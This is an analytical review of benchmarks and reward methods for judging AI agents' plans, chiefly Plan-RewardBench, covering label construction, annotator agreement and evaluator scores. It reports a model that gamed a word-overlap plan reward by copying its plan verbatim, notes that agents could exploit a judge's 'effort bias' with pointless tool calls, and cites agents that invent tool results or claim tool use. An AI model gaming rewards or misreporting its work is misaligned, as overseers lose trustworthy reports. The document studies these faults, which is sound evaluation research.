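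The benchmark provides less evidence about judging whole plans. An item could in principle test for a dead end by offering the €220 and €300 hotels as its two actions. But the published breakdown of errors covers categories such as wrong tools and wrong arguments, so it doesn't show how many items require foresight. The evaluator also never has to decide whether a complete sequence meets the request. It is hard to see how a test built on one wrong action per item would include a fault that arises from two individually reasonable purchases, as in the Lyon trip.

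### Labelling every step of a run

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for every step in complete runs. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, which gave 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps in total. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, a sensible web request that fails because the page is missing gets 0. Two experts labelled each run separately, agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

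The labels also depend on earlier mistakes. After a −1, every later step that depends on the mistake gets −1 too, until the agent corrects it or moves on to an independent part of the task. If booking the €300 hotel gets −1, so does the train purchase that follows, even though the agent picks the cheaper train.

Whether the hotel gets −1 depends on what the agent knew, because evaluators are instructed to use only the information available at that point. If the agent had already seen the train prices, it could have worked out that the trip would be too expensive. If it hadn't, the booking might get +1 or 0, and the first −1 would come later or not at all. Under the same instructions, a step that follows a specific request from the user gets +1 even if it departs from the overall goal, so the booking would get +1 if the user had asked for the €300 hotel by name. These rules are a reasonable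 way to assign blame, but the resulting labels don't measure the value of the booking to the plan.

Even with the rule about later steps, many runs failed although most of their steps were correct.

| Source of the tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Correct steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 89.3% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 91.8% |

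The share of correct steps can also be misleadingly high for an agent that gives up. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks and so made fewer further errors.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as evaluators. Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode did best, matching the human label on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Qwen3-30B, also in its thinking mode, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same two measures. On the longest quarter of the trajectories, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

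Step accuracy is a lenient measure because most steps are correct. Based on the published shares, an evaluator that gave every step +1 would match about 63% of the labels overall and 77% on BFCL. Only three of the 20 models did better than that on BFCL, one of them by about one percentage point. The models leaned towards +1 and found neutral steps hardest to recognise. Fan and colleagues point out that whether a neutral step is useful often depends on what happens later, for example whether the agent uses a document it has found.

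Another experiment tested whether step labels help to select complete runs. For each question from GAIA, a test of research tasks, evaluators used four methods to choose one of eight attempts. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen attempt was right.

| Evaluator | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps | Predicted success only | Predicted success, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
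| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 41.5 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 45.3 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 50.9 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

For every evaluator, the share of +1 steps worked better than the number of +1 steps. Counting favours long runs, and in the benchmark's GAIA data failed runs averaged 7.8 steps, against 4.0 for successful ones. The two best evaluators did better with a prediction for the whole run than with either step measure, and all five improved when they used step labels to choose among the runs they expected to succeed. Step labels therefore seem to add information to a verdict on the whole run, but they are a poor substitute for a good verdict.

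These differences are small in absolute terms. All the percentages are multiples of 1/53, so the set probably had 53 questions. The largest gain for DeepSeek's thinking mode, from 56.6% to 64.2%, then amounts to four questions. Fan and colleagues also had three evaluators judge each step independently, without passing errors on to later steps. The result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek's thinking mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek without thinking.

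### Rewards for written plans

Some developers train agents to write a plan first, and they reward the plan itself. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' *PEARL* (2026), a planner lists sub-tasks and a tool for each, and a separate model carries them out. Each tool that matches the one at the same position in a reference plan of m steps earns a reward of 1/m, so a perfect match earns 1.

Suppose the reference plan for a trip is to search hotels, search trains, book a hotel and book a train. The table shows the scores three other plans would get.

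| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Search trains, search hotels, book a hotel, book a train | 0.5 |
| Check the card balance, then follow the reference plan | 0 |
| Follow the reference plan, but look for hotels in the wrong city | 1 |

The first plan is as good as the reference, and the second may be better, but its extra step moves every tool out of position. The third plan gets the full reward because the reward doesn't compare the descriptions of the sub-tasks. Steps after position m earn nothing, so needless steps at the end don't lower the reward, although Wang, Lu and colleagues write that it penalises plans that are too long.

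The reward nevertheless worked very well in their tests. On ToolHop, a set of questions that each require several dependent tool calls, the trained 7-billion-parameter system answered 56.5% correctly. When they removed the planning reward and kept only a signal for final success, the result fell to 23.4%. The trained system's plans also helped other models, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%.

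ToolHop suits this kind of reward because its tasks may allow few sensible orders for the calls. A task needs about four calls on average, and each call often needs the result of the previous one. The experiment shows that frequent feedback on how closely the steps resemble the right plan can be much better for training than rare feedback on success. It doesn't show that the reward can tell good plans from bad ones where many different plans would work.

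Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, reward an agent for following its plan. The agent splits a question into sub-questions before it searches for anything. The reward then measures the overlap in words between each sub-question and the agent's reasoning at the corresponding step:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the sub-question + words in the reasoning)

The plan reward is 1 if the average overlap is above 0.25, and otherwise it equals the average overlap. This reward applies only when the final answer shares no words with the correct answer.

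The sub-question "In which year was the film's director born?" has eight words. If the agent's reasoning repeats all eight in a passage of 40 words, the overlap is 16/48, or 0.33, and a plan made up of such steps gets full marks. If the passage has 60 words, the overlap is 16/68, or 0.24, and the reward drops from 1 to 0.24. An agent may also lose marks for paraphrasing the sub-question or for sensibly changing its plan after reading a document. But it can get full marks for sticking to a useless plan, such as one that asks about the film's budget when the question is about the director's birthplace.

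Removing the plan reward lowered the share of exact answers on multi-step questions by 1.7 percentage points for one version of a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for another. When Qian and colleagues dropped the threshold and used the overlap itself as the reward, the model learned to satisfy this surface measure by copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed after about 90 steps.

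*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, to score a plan from 1 to 5 on correctness (whether it fulfils the task), executability (whether it is clear and the agent can follow it) and standardisation (whether its format is consistent), then adds the three scores. Format counts as much as correctness, so a consistently formatted plan that fails the task can outscore a correct one. For example, a failing plan with scores of 2, 5 and 5 would get 12 points, while a correct plan with scores of 5, 4 and 2 would get 11.

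The judge's instructions also base correctness on what happened when the agent acted on the plan, and executability on how closely the agent followed it. A sensible plan can therefore get a lower score because the agent carried it out badly. The training reward also includes a score for completing the task efficiently, which should offset some of these errors.

Lu and colleagues' ablation removed the whole training stage that contained the plan score and gave that stage's training time to the other two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Average performance fell by 4.33% in relative terms, about the same as the 4.20% drop when they removed the stage that teaches the agent to follow plans. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the final results, so any bias it has towards certain kinds of plan could affect both the training and the test.

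### Comparing the futures of two choices

*Choosing Before Acting* presents CITA, a system that tries to estimate value directly. It includes a model that predicts the probability of success for each possible next tool and its confidence in that prediction. The agent proposes several calls and carries out the one with the highest product of probability and confidence.

A log records only what the agent did, so it doesn't show what would have happened after a different choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues create the missing comparisons in three ways:

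- They match similar situations in different logs and compare the success rates after different tools.
- They simulate sequences of tools by giving each tool, and each transition between tools, a probability of working. The value of a sequence is the product of these probabilities.
- They ask a language model to imagine several steps after each of two choices and judge whether the task could succeed.

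The model learns to predict both values and, through a separate penalty, the difference between them. Across three benchmarks and two small agent models, GPT-4o judged 49.7% of tasks successful with the full system and 41.9% without the penalty. When the agent proposed only one call at each step, leaving nothing to compare, the success rate was 42.8%.

The predictions were much better for short tasks. On TOUCAN, where runs average about 3.2 tool calls, predicted and observed differences in value had a correlation of 0.90. On Toolathlon, where runs average about 13.5 calls, the correlation was 0.31. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but one would expect a lower correlation if success depends on many later decisions.

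CITA also uses the predictions as a training reward, averaging them over the run and giving more weight to confident ones. Replacing this with a simple mean lowered the success rate from 49.7% to 46.5%. Any average can reward a run that looked promising but ended badly. For example, a run with values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a higher mean than one with values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the last value alone. A second reward, based on the task as a whole, may correct some of these cases.

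All three methods also produce training pairs that compare only different tools, such as searching for trains and booking a hotel. Booking the €220 hotel and booking the €300 one use the same tool with different details, so the model isn't directly trained to choose between them.

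## How Plan-RewardBench builds its pairs

In Plan-RewardBench, the evaluator receives a user's request, a list of the available tools and two complete trajectories, and picks the better trajectory. The benchmark has no labels for single steps. Both trajectories respond to the same request with the same tools, so they can differ only in the agent's behaviour and the results it gets. Wang and colleagues sort the 1,171 pairs into four families.

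| Family | Pairs | Situation | Most common faults in the rejected trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Planning | 484 | The task needs several tool calls | Redundant calls (53.9%), partial completion (18.9%) |
| Robust Error Recovery | 361 | A tool fails or returns nothing useful | Repeating the failed call unchanged (27.2%), invented results (22.2%) |
| Tool-Irrelevance | 275 | No available tool does what the user wants | Claiming to have used a tool (43.7%), ineffective or unnecessary calls (29.1%) |
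| Safety Refusal | 51 | The agent has to decide whether to refuse | Unsafe help (44.2%), refusing a harmless request (17.3%) |

Plan-RewardBench splits Complex Planning by whether the user sends one message or several, and by difficulty, which depends on how long the trajectory is and how complex the constraints are. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and includes the request and the list of tools in the count.

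| Planning split | Pairs | Average turns | Tokens, preferred | Tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user message, easy | 144 | 7.1 | 1,186 | 1,247 |
| One user message, hard | 158 | 13.5 | 4,340 | 4,355 |
| Several user messages, easy | 109 | 11.9 | 3,405 | 3,431 |
| Several user messages, hard | 73 | 20.9 | 6,523 | 6,554 |

The turns apparently include messages from the agent and the tools, since even tasks with one user message average at least seven.

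### What earlier tests left out

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduced FC-RewardBench, which has 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect set of tool calls. In 650 cases the incorrect set has a wrong value, such as five players in a game instead of six, and in 403 it names the wrong function. The evaluator is given no tool results or later steps. A different paper with the same short title, *ToolRM* (2025), takes its tasks from longer conversations, but its evaluators still compare single responses.

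*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers more of an agent's work, including what it sees on a screen. Of its 1,136 pairs, 655 concern planning, but the published planning examples are all about the next action. In one, an agent is checking the balance of a gift card and has already entered the card number. The correct response types the PIN, and the incorrect one types the card number again. The 149 planning pairs drawn from a dataset of travel itineraries with constraints may be closer to tests of a whole plan.

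Wang and colleagues use a short conversation to show what such tests can miss. A user asks about the weather in Tokyo and then about a flight. The agent makes two correct calls, but the flight service returns an error. The agent still reports that the flight is on time and leaves at 10:00. An evaluator that checked only the calls would find nothing wrong, and one that saw only the final message would find it clear and helpful. To catch the fault, an evaluator has to compare the message with the tool result.

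### From one task to many trajectories

The tasks come from Toucan, a public collection of 1.5 million agent trajectories. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (*TOUCAN*, 2025) had five language models write tasks for 495 real tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One of the models, Kimi-K2, also rated each task for qualities such as realism and difficulty, and the researchers removed the weaker tasks. Agents then attempted the remaining tasks with the real tools, so the recorded results are real.

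Toucan's design limits how much planning its tasks need. Each task in the core collection targets at most three tools, although an agent may call the same tool several times. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues also left out every server that needs an account or an access key. An agent can therefore look up facts, do calculations or draw pictures, but it can rarely buy a ticket or send an email. Dead ends like the €300 hotel are probably rare, because a search or a calculation doesn't spend money or close off other options.

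Plan-RewardBench made its longer conversations by having a language model either split a complex task into a series of smaller questions or add follow-up questions to a finished conversation. When a task is split, the user's messages contain part of the plan. If a user asks for a train, then for a hotel and then for the total price, the agent no longer has to work out that order. But a language model also made some tasks harder by adding constraints.

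Wang and colleagues reran the selected tasks with six models: Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2 and gpt-oss-120b. They used two agent frameworks and varied the instructions and the randomness of the output, so each task produced both good trajectories and ones with natural mistakes. They then removed trajectories with malformed tool calls or severe execution failures. This makes it harder for a reward model to pass the benchmark by judging formatting alone, though a few formatting errors remain. In one published error-recovery example, the rejected trajectory has a tool call with a missing bracket.

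These unaltered runs account for 70% of the trajectories in the benchmark.

### Adding faults to good trajectories

Another 8% of the trajectories contain a fault that a program inserted by rule. For planning tasks, the program can:

- drop or swap a constraint, such as a budget, a deadline or a required order
- corrupt a dependency between steps
- introduce an arithmetic or budget mistake
- replace an item with a similar one.

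In the Lyon trip, a dropped constraint could be the €200 limit, and a corrupted dependency could be a room booked for 15 May when the train arrives on 14 May. To find either fault, an evaluator has to compare parts of the trajectory that may be far apart.

The remaining 22% are minimal edits. GPT-5 and other models took one of the highest-scoring trajectories and made one aspect of it worse, for example by having the agent follow a constraint that the user had since changed. They could rewrite only the agent's text, not the tool calls or their results, and had to keep the style similar.

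Wang and colleagues discarded edited trajectories if the edit changed the user's request, accidentally contradicted a tool result, or made the trajectory easy to identify by its length or format. If the percentages count both sides of every pair, and every edited trajectory is on the rejected side, edited trajectories make up 60% of the rejected ones.

### Scoring and pairing

Wang and colleagues turned this pool of trajectories into labelled pairs in four stages:

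1. A panel gives each trajectory three scores from 1 to 5, using a rubric for its family. The middle score counts. The judges also tag faults, and a majority decides which tags stay.
2. A further review covers trajectories whose scores differ by two points or more, conflicting tags for serious faults, and ties between candidates. Cases that are still unclear drop out.
3. A high-scoring trajectory becomes the preferred one and a lower-scoring attempt at the same task becomes the rejected one. Some pairs are one point apart and others two or more. The selection also takes account of length and of how much of the text comes from tools.
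4. A judge compares the two trajectories directly, and the pair stays only if this verdict matches the scores.

The gap between the scores doesn't determine whether a planning task is in an easy or hard split. A long task with many constraints is in a hard split even if one attempt is obviously worse, and a short, easy task can have two nearly equal attempts.

The judges use the planning rubric to check whether the agent covered the necessary subtasks, chose suitable tools and settings, reused information it already had, and gave a complete answer consistent with the tool results.

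| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | All subtasks done with the correct tools, no redundant calls, and a consistent answer |
| 4 | Correct and complete, with a minor inefficiency such as one or two redundant calls |
| 3 | Main task done, but with significant redundancy or a minor loss of context |
| 2 | Missing subtasks, wrong tools or wrong settings, but nothing invented |
| 1 | An invented tool result or tool call, or complete failure to address the task |

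A call is redundant if an earlier successful call to the same tool, with equivalent settings, already returned the information. Retrying after an error doesn't count, and neither does refreshing a result at the user's request. This definition is sensible because it doesn't penalise an agent merely for gathering information.

### What counts as planning

Invented results are the most serious fault in the rubric, but they are rare among the rejected planning trajectories.

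| Main fault in rejected planning trajectories | Share |
|---|---|
| Redundant calls | 53.9% |
| Partial completion | 18.9% |
| Too much text | 17.6% |
| Wrong tool or settings | 5.9% |
| Invented results | 3.8% |

In more than 70% of the rejected trajectories, the main fault is therefore a redundant call or excessive length. The agents may still have reached the goal in many of them. Wasted calls make a plan worse, but an evaluator can often find them by looking for two similar calls, without judging whether the plan meets the request.

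If the preferred trajectories contained no redundant calls, an evaluator that noticed only redundant calls and guessed on the other pairs would score about 77% on planning. It would score lower if some preferred trajectories also repeat calls, which the rubric allows even for a score of 4. Still, a good score on these pairs would not by itself be evidence that an evaluator can recognise a missed goal or an exceeded budget.

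Wang and colleagues print one planning pair in full, and it is of this kind. A user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, and the agent finds that it is 30. The user then asks it to solve (x + 2)² − 3x = 30 and check the solutions, and finally asks what would happen if the total were 50 instead. The agent solves the new equation and gets the same answers in both trajectories, but it does so immediately in the preferred one and only after adding 5, 10 and 15 again in the rejected one.

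The label is reasonable because the extra addition is pointless. To recognise that, an evaluator has to remember a result from the start of the conversation and notice that the user has replaced it. But the mistake is small. The preferred trajectory has five tool calls and the rejected one has six, so dividing the shortest plan's length by the actual length would still give the rejected plan a score of 0.83. The two replies also differ in style, and the rejected one begins with "Great question!"

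Minimal edits leave every tool call intact, so they test whether an evaluator can check the agent's account of its work, rather than whether it can tell a good sequence of actions from a bad one. Suppose the Lyon agent had booked the 06:30 train and the €118 room, for a total of €178. An edit could change the total in its closing message to €168. The message would then be wrong, but the bookings would be the same.

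For many Toucan tasks, however, that account is what the user wants. If someone asks for the cheapest of several options and the agent finds the right data but recommends the wrong option, it has failed the task even though every call was correct. In such cases, editing the text can change whether the agent reaches the goal. The edited trajectory may also be paired with a preferred trajectory from a different run, in which case the actions can differ too.

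Stale constraints and corrupted dependencies come closest to testing the quality of the whole plan. Suppose the user first asks for a hotel near the station and later needs one near the airport. An agent that still books near the station may make valid calls and describe them accurately, so an evaluator can detect the fault only by comparing the booking with the user's later message. Similarly, if the hotel date doesn't match the train, each booking may still look correct on its own.

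The published breakdown doesn't show how many pairs test these faults. The rubric has a tag for lost context, which should cover forgotten constraints, but the breakdown has no matching category. Such cases may be counted under partial completions or wrong settings, or there may be very few of them. The breakdown has a category for excessive text that isn't in the planning rubric.

The rubric also has little about limits such as a budget. According to the judges' instructions, the user's messages define the constraints, but none of the conditions for a score mentions whether the plan meets them. The original Lyon trip, at €213, includes a train and a hotel, and the agent uses the right tools without repetition and ends with a true report. On a literal reading, that trip could get a 5, while a €178 trip in which the agent searched for trains twice would get a 4.

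A strong language model judge would probably notice the broken budget and lower the score anyway. But it would be relying on its own understanding of the task, and judges may differ on whether the fault deserves a 3, a 2 or a 1.

### How reliable the labels are

The labels come from language models, so the benchmark partly measures whether one evaluator agrees with others. Wang and colleagues did not let models label trajectories they had generated or edited, which should limit any tendency to favour their own work. They could also remove doubtful pairs at the panel stage, in the further review and in the final comparison.

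These checks are less independent than they may seem. Every trajectory gets three scores, but the paper lists only two models for all of the labelling work, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them may have scored each trajectory twice. The final side-by-side comparison can catch random errors, but if both models tend to overlook the same kind of fault, they may overlook it again there. GPT-5.1 is also closely related to GPT-5, which made some of the minimal edits.

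Two human annotators checked a sample of 291 pairs. Each picked the better trajectory using the same rubrics, and a third annotator settled their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was lowest for planning.

| Family | Pairs checked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Refusal | 51 | 0.86 |
| Tool-Irrelevance | 80 | 0.81 |
| Robust Error Recovery | 80 | 0.75 |
| Complex Planning | 80 | 0.71 |

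Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both choices are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.71 means the annotators agreed on about 85% of the planning pairs. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each annotator would have picked the better trajectory about 92% of the time. Agreement of 85% is good for a task in which some differences are as small as one extra addition. It also suggests that an evaluator could score somewhat below 100% without making any clear mistakes.

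Wang and colleagues report how often the annotators in the audit agreed with each other, but not how often they agreed with the benchmark's labels. The reported agreement could therefore include cases where the annotators agreed that a label was wrong. The planning sample also covers only 80 of the 484 pairs, and the paper gives no separate figures for the easy and hard splits.

Some of the evaluators also helped produce the trajectories they judge. Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 generated 49% of all the trajectories, and GPT-5 made some of the edits. *AgentLens* found that judges often favour agents from their own model family. Such a preference would help an evaluator when its own trajectory is the preferred one and hurt it when its trajectory is the rejected one. *Plan-RewardBench* doesn't report how many of each model's trajectories are preferred or rejected, so the direction of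 any bias is unknown.

Matching for length seems to have worked well for planning. The average lengths of preferred and rejected trajectories differ by less than 1% in three of the four planning splits and by about 5% in the fourth, even though redundant calls would normally make rejected trajectories longer. Similar averages don't guarantee that each pair is matched in length, but they make a simple preference for short or long answers less useful. In Safety Refusal, by contrast, rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and preferred ones 1,219, so length could be a useful cue.

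The examples from the other families raise further doubts about what some pairs measure. In the safety example, the two trajectories differ only in the agent's last reply, after 38 identical messages, so an evaluator could probably judge the pair from the user's final request and the two replies. In the tool-irrelevance example, a parent asks about a storm, but the agent has only tools for finding wallpaper. In both trajectories, the agent wrongly offers to look up the weather with other tools. The rejected trajectory is worse only because the agent also asks which weather website the parent prefers.

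Luck may have affected the error-recovery example. In both trajectories, the agent corrects a faulty drawing command and then requests the picture again. The tool returns the picture in the preferred trajectory but only a heading in the rejected one. The agent in the rejected trajectory then repeats the request to no effect, which is a fault, but the agent in the preferred trajectory never faced the same problem.

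The most serious risk for a test of planning is that the labelling judges overlook faults. If the judges gave the €213 Lyon trip a 5 and the €178 trip with a repeated search a 4, the benchmark would label the more expensive trip as better. An evaluator that added up the prices and chose the cheaper trip would lose the point, while one that only looked for repeated calls would gain it.

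## What evaluators scored on Plan-RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators on Plan-RewardBench: six scalar reward models, three generative reward models and twelve LLM judges. They gave the judges and generative models each pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy across the two. Qwen-Plus, one of the LLM judges, had the highest overall score, just under 70%.

### Results by type of evaluator

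The table shows, for twelve of the evaluators, the percentage of pairs in which each chose the preferred trajectory. The overall score is the average of seven splits, four for planning and one for each of the other families. The last column combines the four planning splits and gives every pair equal weight.

| Evaluator | Type | Overall | One message, easy | One message, hard | Several messages, easy | Several messages, hard | All planning |
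|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 70.0 | 84.6 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 69.1 | 81.1 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 68.5 | 83.9 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | LLM judge | 67.4 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 60.2 | 72.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | LLM judge | 61.1 | 73.0 | 49.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | LLM judge | 50.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 52.7 |
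| Inf-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 69.2 | 79.9 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2, 7B | Scalar | 67.0 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 66.5 | 64.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2, 27B | Scalar | 52.8 | 55.6 | 44.9 | 58.9 | 49.1 | 51.9 |
| RRM, 32B | Generative | 66.5 | 75.2 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 62.1 | 70.3 |
| M-Prometheus, 14B | Generative | 65.1 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 67.4 |

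The choice of model mattered more than its type or size. Inf-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, came within a point of Qwen-Plus. InternLM2, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, did almost as well on planning, while QRM-Gemma-2, with 27 billion, scored barely above chance. Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, beat GPT-5 on planning by six points. All the evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

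Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar models are weak at planning but can make good use of explicit signals such as error messages. One scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had the highest error-recovery score of any evaluator, 75.4%, though the judge Qwen3-30B was close behind with 74.9%. The planning results don't fit the claim that scalar models are weak at planning. The scalar model Inf-ORM beat nine of the twelve judges on planning, and InternLM2, another scalar model, beat seven.

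The types of evaluator differed most on safety. The judges scored between 40.7% and 84.8%, with GPT-5 the highest. No scalar model scored above 58.5%. The overall score gives the 51 safety pairs as much weight as the 361 error-recovery pairs. If every pair counted equally, Qwen3-30B, which had the lowest safety score, would rise from 66.8% to 69.4% and overtake GPT-5, at 69.0%.

The planning scores are low, given that the most common fault is a redundant call. An evaluator that detected redundant calls and chose at random on the other pairs could score about 77%, but all 21 evaluators scored lower. They must have missed many of the redundant calls or given them little weight, unless they did worse than chance on the other pairs or the preferred trajectories often had redundant calls too. Human annotators agreed with each other on about 85% of the planning pairs, so the evaluators could still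 improve.

### Guessing, missing the fault or disagreeing with the rubric

The hardest planning split, with several user messages and complex tasks, has only 73 pairs. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of two thirds on 73 pairs has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Qwen-Plus's lead over InternLM2 on this split is 2.5 points, or about two pairs, so it means very little. Its lead over GPT-5 is 23 points, or about 17 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance.

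GPT-5 scored 45.8%, which is less than one standard error below 50% and so consistent with guessing. The same is true of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QRM-Gemma-2. Only Llama-3.2-8B, at 36.2%, is more than two standard errors below 50%. GPT-5's failure to do better than guessing still needs explaining, because several smaller models got more than 60% right.

GPT-5 judged 99.6% of PlanBench's plans correctly and scored 83.9% on Plan-RewardBench's easy single-message tasks. It may still have been unable to follow the longer plans, but it would be surprising if a 4-billion-parameter model could follow a long conversation better than GPT-5.

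Alternatively, GPT-5 may have detected the faults but not penalised them. Redundant calls and excessive text are the main faults in 71.5% of the rejected planning trajectories. Suppose this split has the same mix, and GPT-5 was right on 80% of the pairs with other faults. To score 45.8% overall, it would have to be right on only 32% of the pairs with redundant calls or excessive text, which means it would prefer the repetitive or wordy trajectory about two times out of three.

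That is plausible for a judge that treats a second call as a sensible check and a long answer as a thorough one. Some users would agree with that judge when both trajectories reach the goal. But GPT-5 usually agreed with the labels on the easy tasks, so it can't have a strong general preference for repetition. Perhaps the repeated call is often the only real difference between two short trajectories, while long ones differ in other ways that a judge may consider more important.

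The judges' instructions may also have affected their results. Wang and colleagues used different prompts for different families, but the prompts they print are for scoring one trajectory from 1 to 5, so it is unclear how much of the rubric's definition of a redundant call was in the prompts for comparing two trajectories. The models that labelled the pairs, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, had the full rubric, and they are closely related to two of the judges that did worst on this split.

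GPT-5 had edited the rejected trajectory in some pairs, and a bias towards its own writing could also have lowered its score on them. But Gemini 3 Flash, which made no edits, scored almost as low.

Reasoning at length before answering didn't reliably improve scores. The version of Qwen3-235B that does this scored 66.8% on all planning pairs, compared with 74.2% for the other version, although the reasoning version scored 13 points higher on safety. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, scored 71.9% on planning, so lengthy reasoning doesn't always lead to a low score.

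Judges write a critique with each choice, and these critiques could help separate these explanations. GPT-5 disagrees with the rubric if it mentions the repeated call and dismisses it, but it probably missed the call if it never mentions it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each happens. Until someone does, low scores on this split are weak evidence that an evaluator can't recognise a good plan.

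### Recurring mistakes

Wang and colleagues describe several patterns in the evaluators' errors. They don't report how often each occurs or which evaluators are most prone to it, so the patterns can't explain the scores in detail.

In planning tasks, weaker judges often miss a change in the request. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest flight on Friday and then change the day to Saturday. One agent finishes the Friday search and presents a clear answer, while another starts again and finds only a partial answer for Saturday. Judges that miss the change prefer the first agent, although its answer is for the wrong day. This pattern is the clearest failure to evaluate the whole plan, because a judge can spot the mistake only by taking the user's latest message into account.

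Even here, a judge may have noticed the new message but given more weight to the completed search. Scoring the same two trajectories without the message about Saturday would help show whether this happened. If the judge's preference were just as strong, the message would have had no effect on the verdict.

When no tool is relevant, judges often rate an agent that makes unnecessary calls above one that answers directly. Wang and colleagues call this an "effort bias". It favours a surface feature, since tool use is visible without checking whether the tools were useful. An agent trained on such scores could raise its reward by adding pointless calls. The bias would also lower a judge's score on planning, where the rejected trajectory often has the extra call.

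In error recovery, judges tend to give credit for any retry, even one that repeats the failed call unchanged. A judge can assess such a retry from the two calls and the error message between them, without understanding the whole plan. It does have to understand the message, because repeating the call makes sense after a temporary network failure but not after an error about a missing setting. Judges that reward the retry in both cases are responding to the appearance of persistence.

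*AndroidFlux* (2026) reports a similar weakness in reward models for agents that operate phones. One reward model was trained on UI-Genie, a dataset made by inserting errors into clean trajectories. It ranked about 90% of UI-Genie's test pairs correctly, but was near chance on 100 pairs that tested whether it preferred the action that would recover from a failure. Doubling the training data improved the result by only 3 points. Training a model to spot inserted errors evidently doesn't teach it what an agent should do next. This is one reason to prefer benchmarks such as Plan-RewardBench, in which most trajectories are unaltered.

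Judges make two kinds of safety error. Some prefer an agent that says it lacks the tools for a harmful request to one that refuses because the request is harmful. Others overlook a harmful final reply when it follows a long series of helpful ones. In the second case, the judge may have processed the whole trajectory but relied on a general impression, letting many good steps outweigh a single harmful one that should have decided the verdict.

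### Accuracy on long trajectories

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens and drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators do worse than chance. They found the steepest drop among the judges that compare two trajectories, and suggest this is because those judges have to read twice as much.

Very few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens. The longest trajectory has 29,622 tokens, including the request and the list of tools, so a scalar model never receives 32,000 tokens at once. Two trajectories together can exceed that length only in error recovery and the two hard planning splits. In the planning splits, that would require the longest preferred and longest rejected trajectories to be in the same pair, which would still have fewer than 36,000 tokens. An average error-recovery pair has about 9,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't report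 how many pairs exceed 32,000 tokens, but if there were ten, the standard error would be about 16 points.

They also break the results down by the number of turns, and here the judges hold up better than the scalar models.

| Turns | Judges | Scalar models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
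| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 | 13.8 |

The judges did better on the longest conversations than on the shortest ones, while the scalar models fell almost to chance. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one measures length in turns and the other in tokens, and a single tool result can be longer than twenty short messages. But they support opposite conclusions about which type of evaluator handles long trajectories better.

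The rows also differ in more than length. Most conversations with up to five turns probably come from Tool-Irrelevance, which averages 2.2 turns and where judges score about 61%, so the judges' low accuracy on these conversations may have nothing to do with length. The last row may also contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues give a combined figure for each row, which in the first four rows is the average of the two types. In the last row it is 57.5, but the average would be 58.9.

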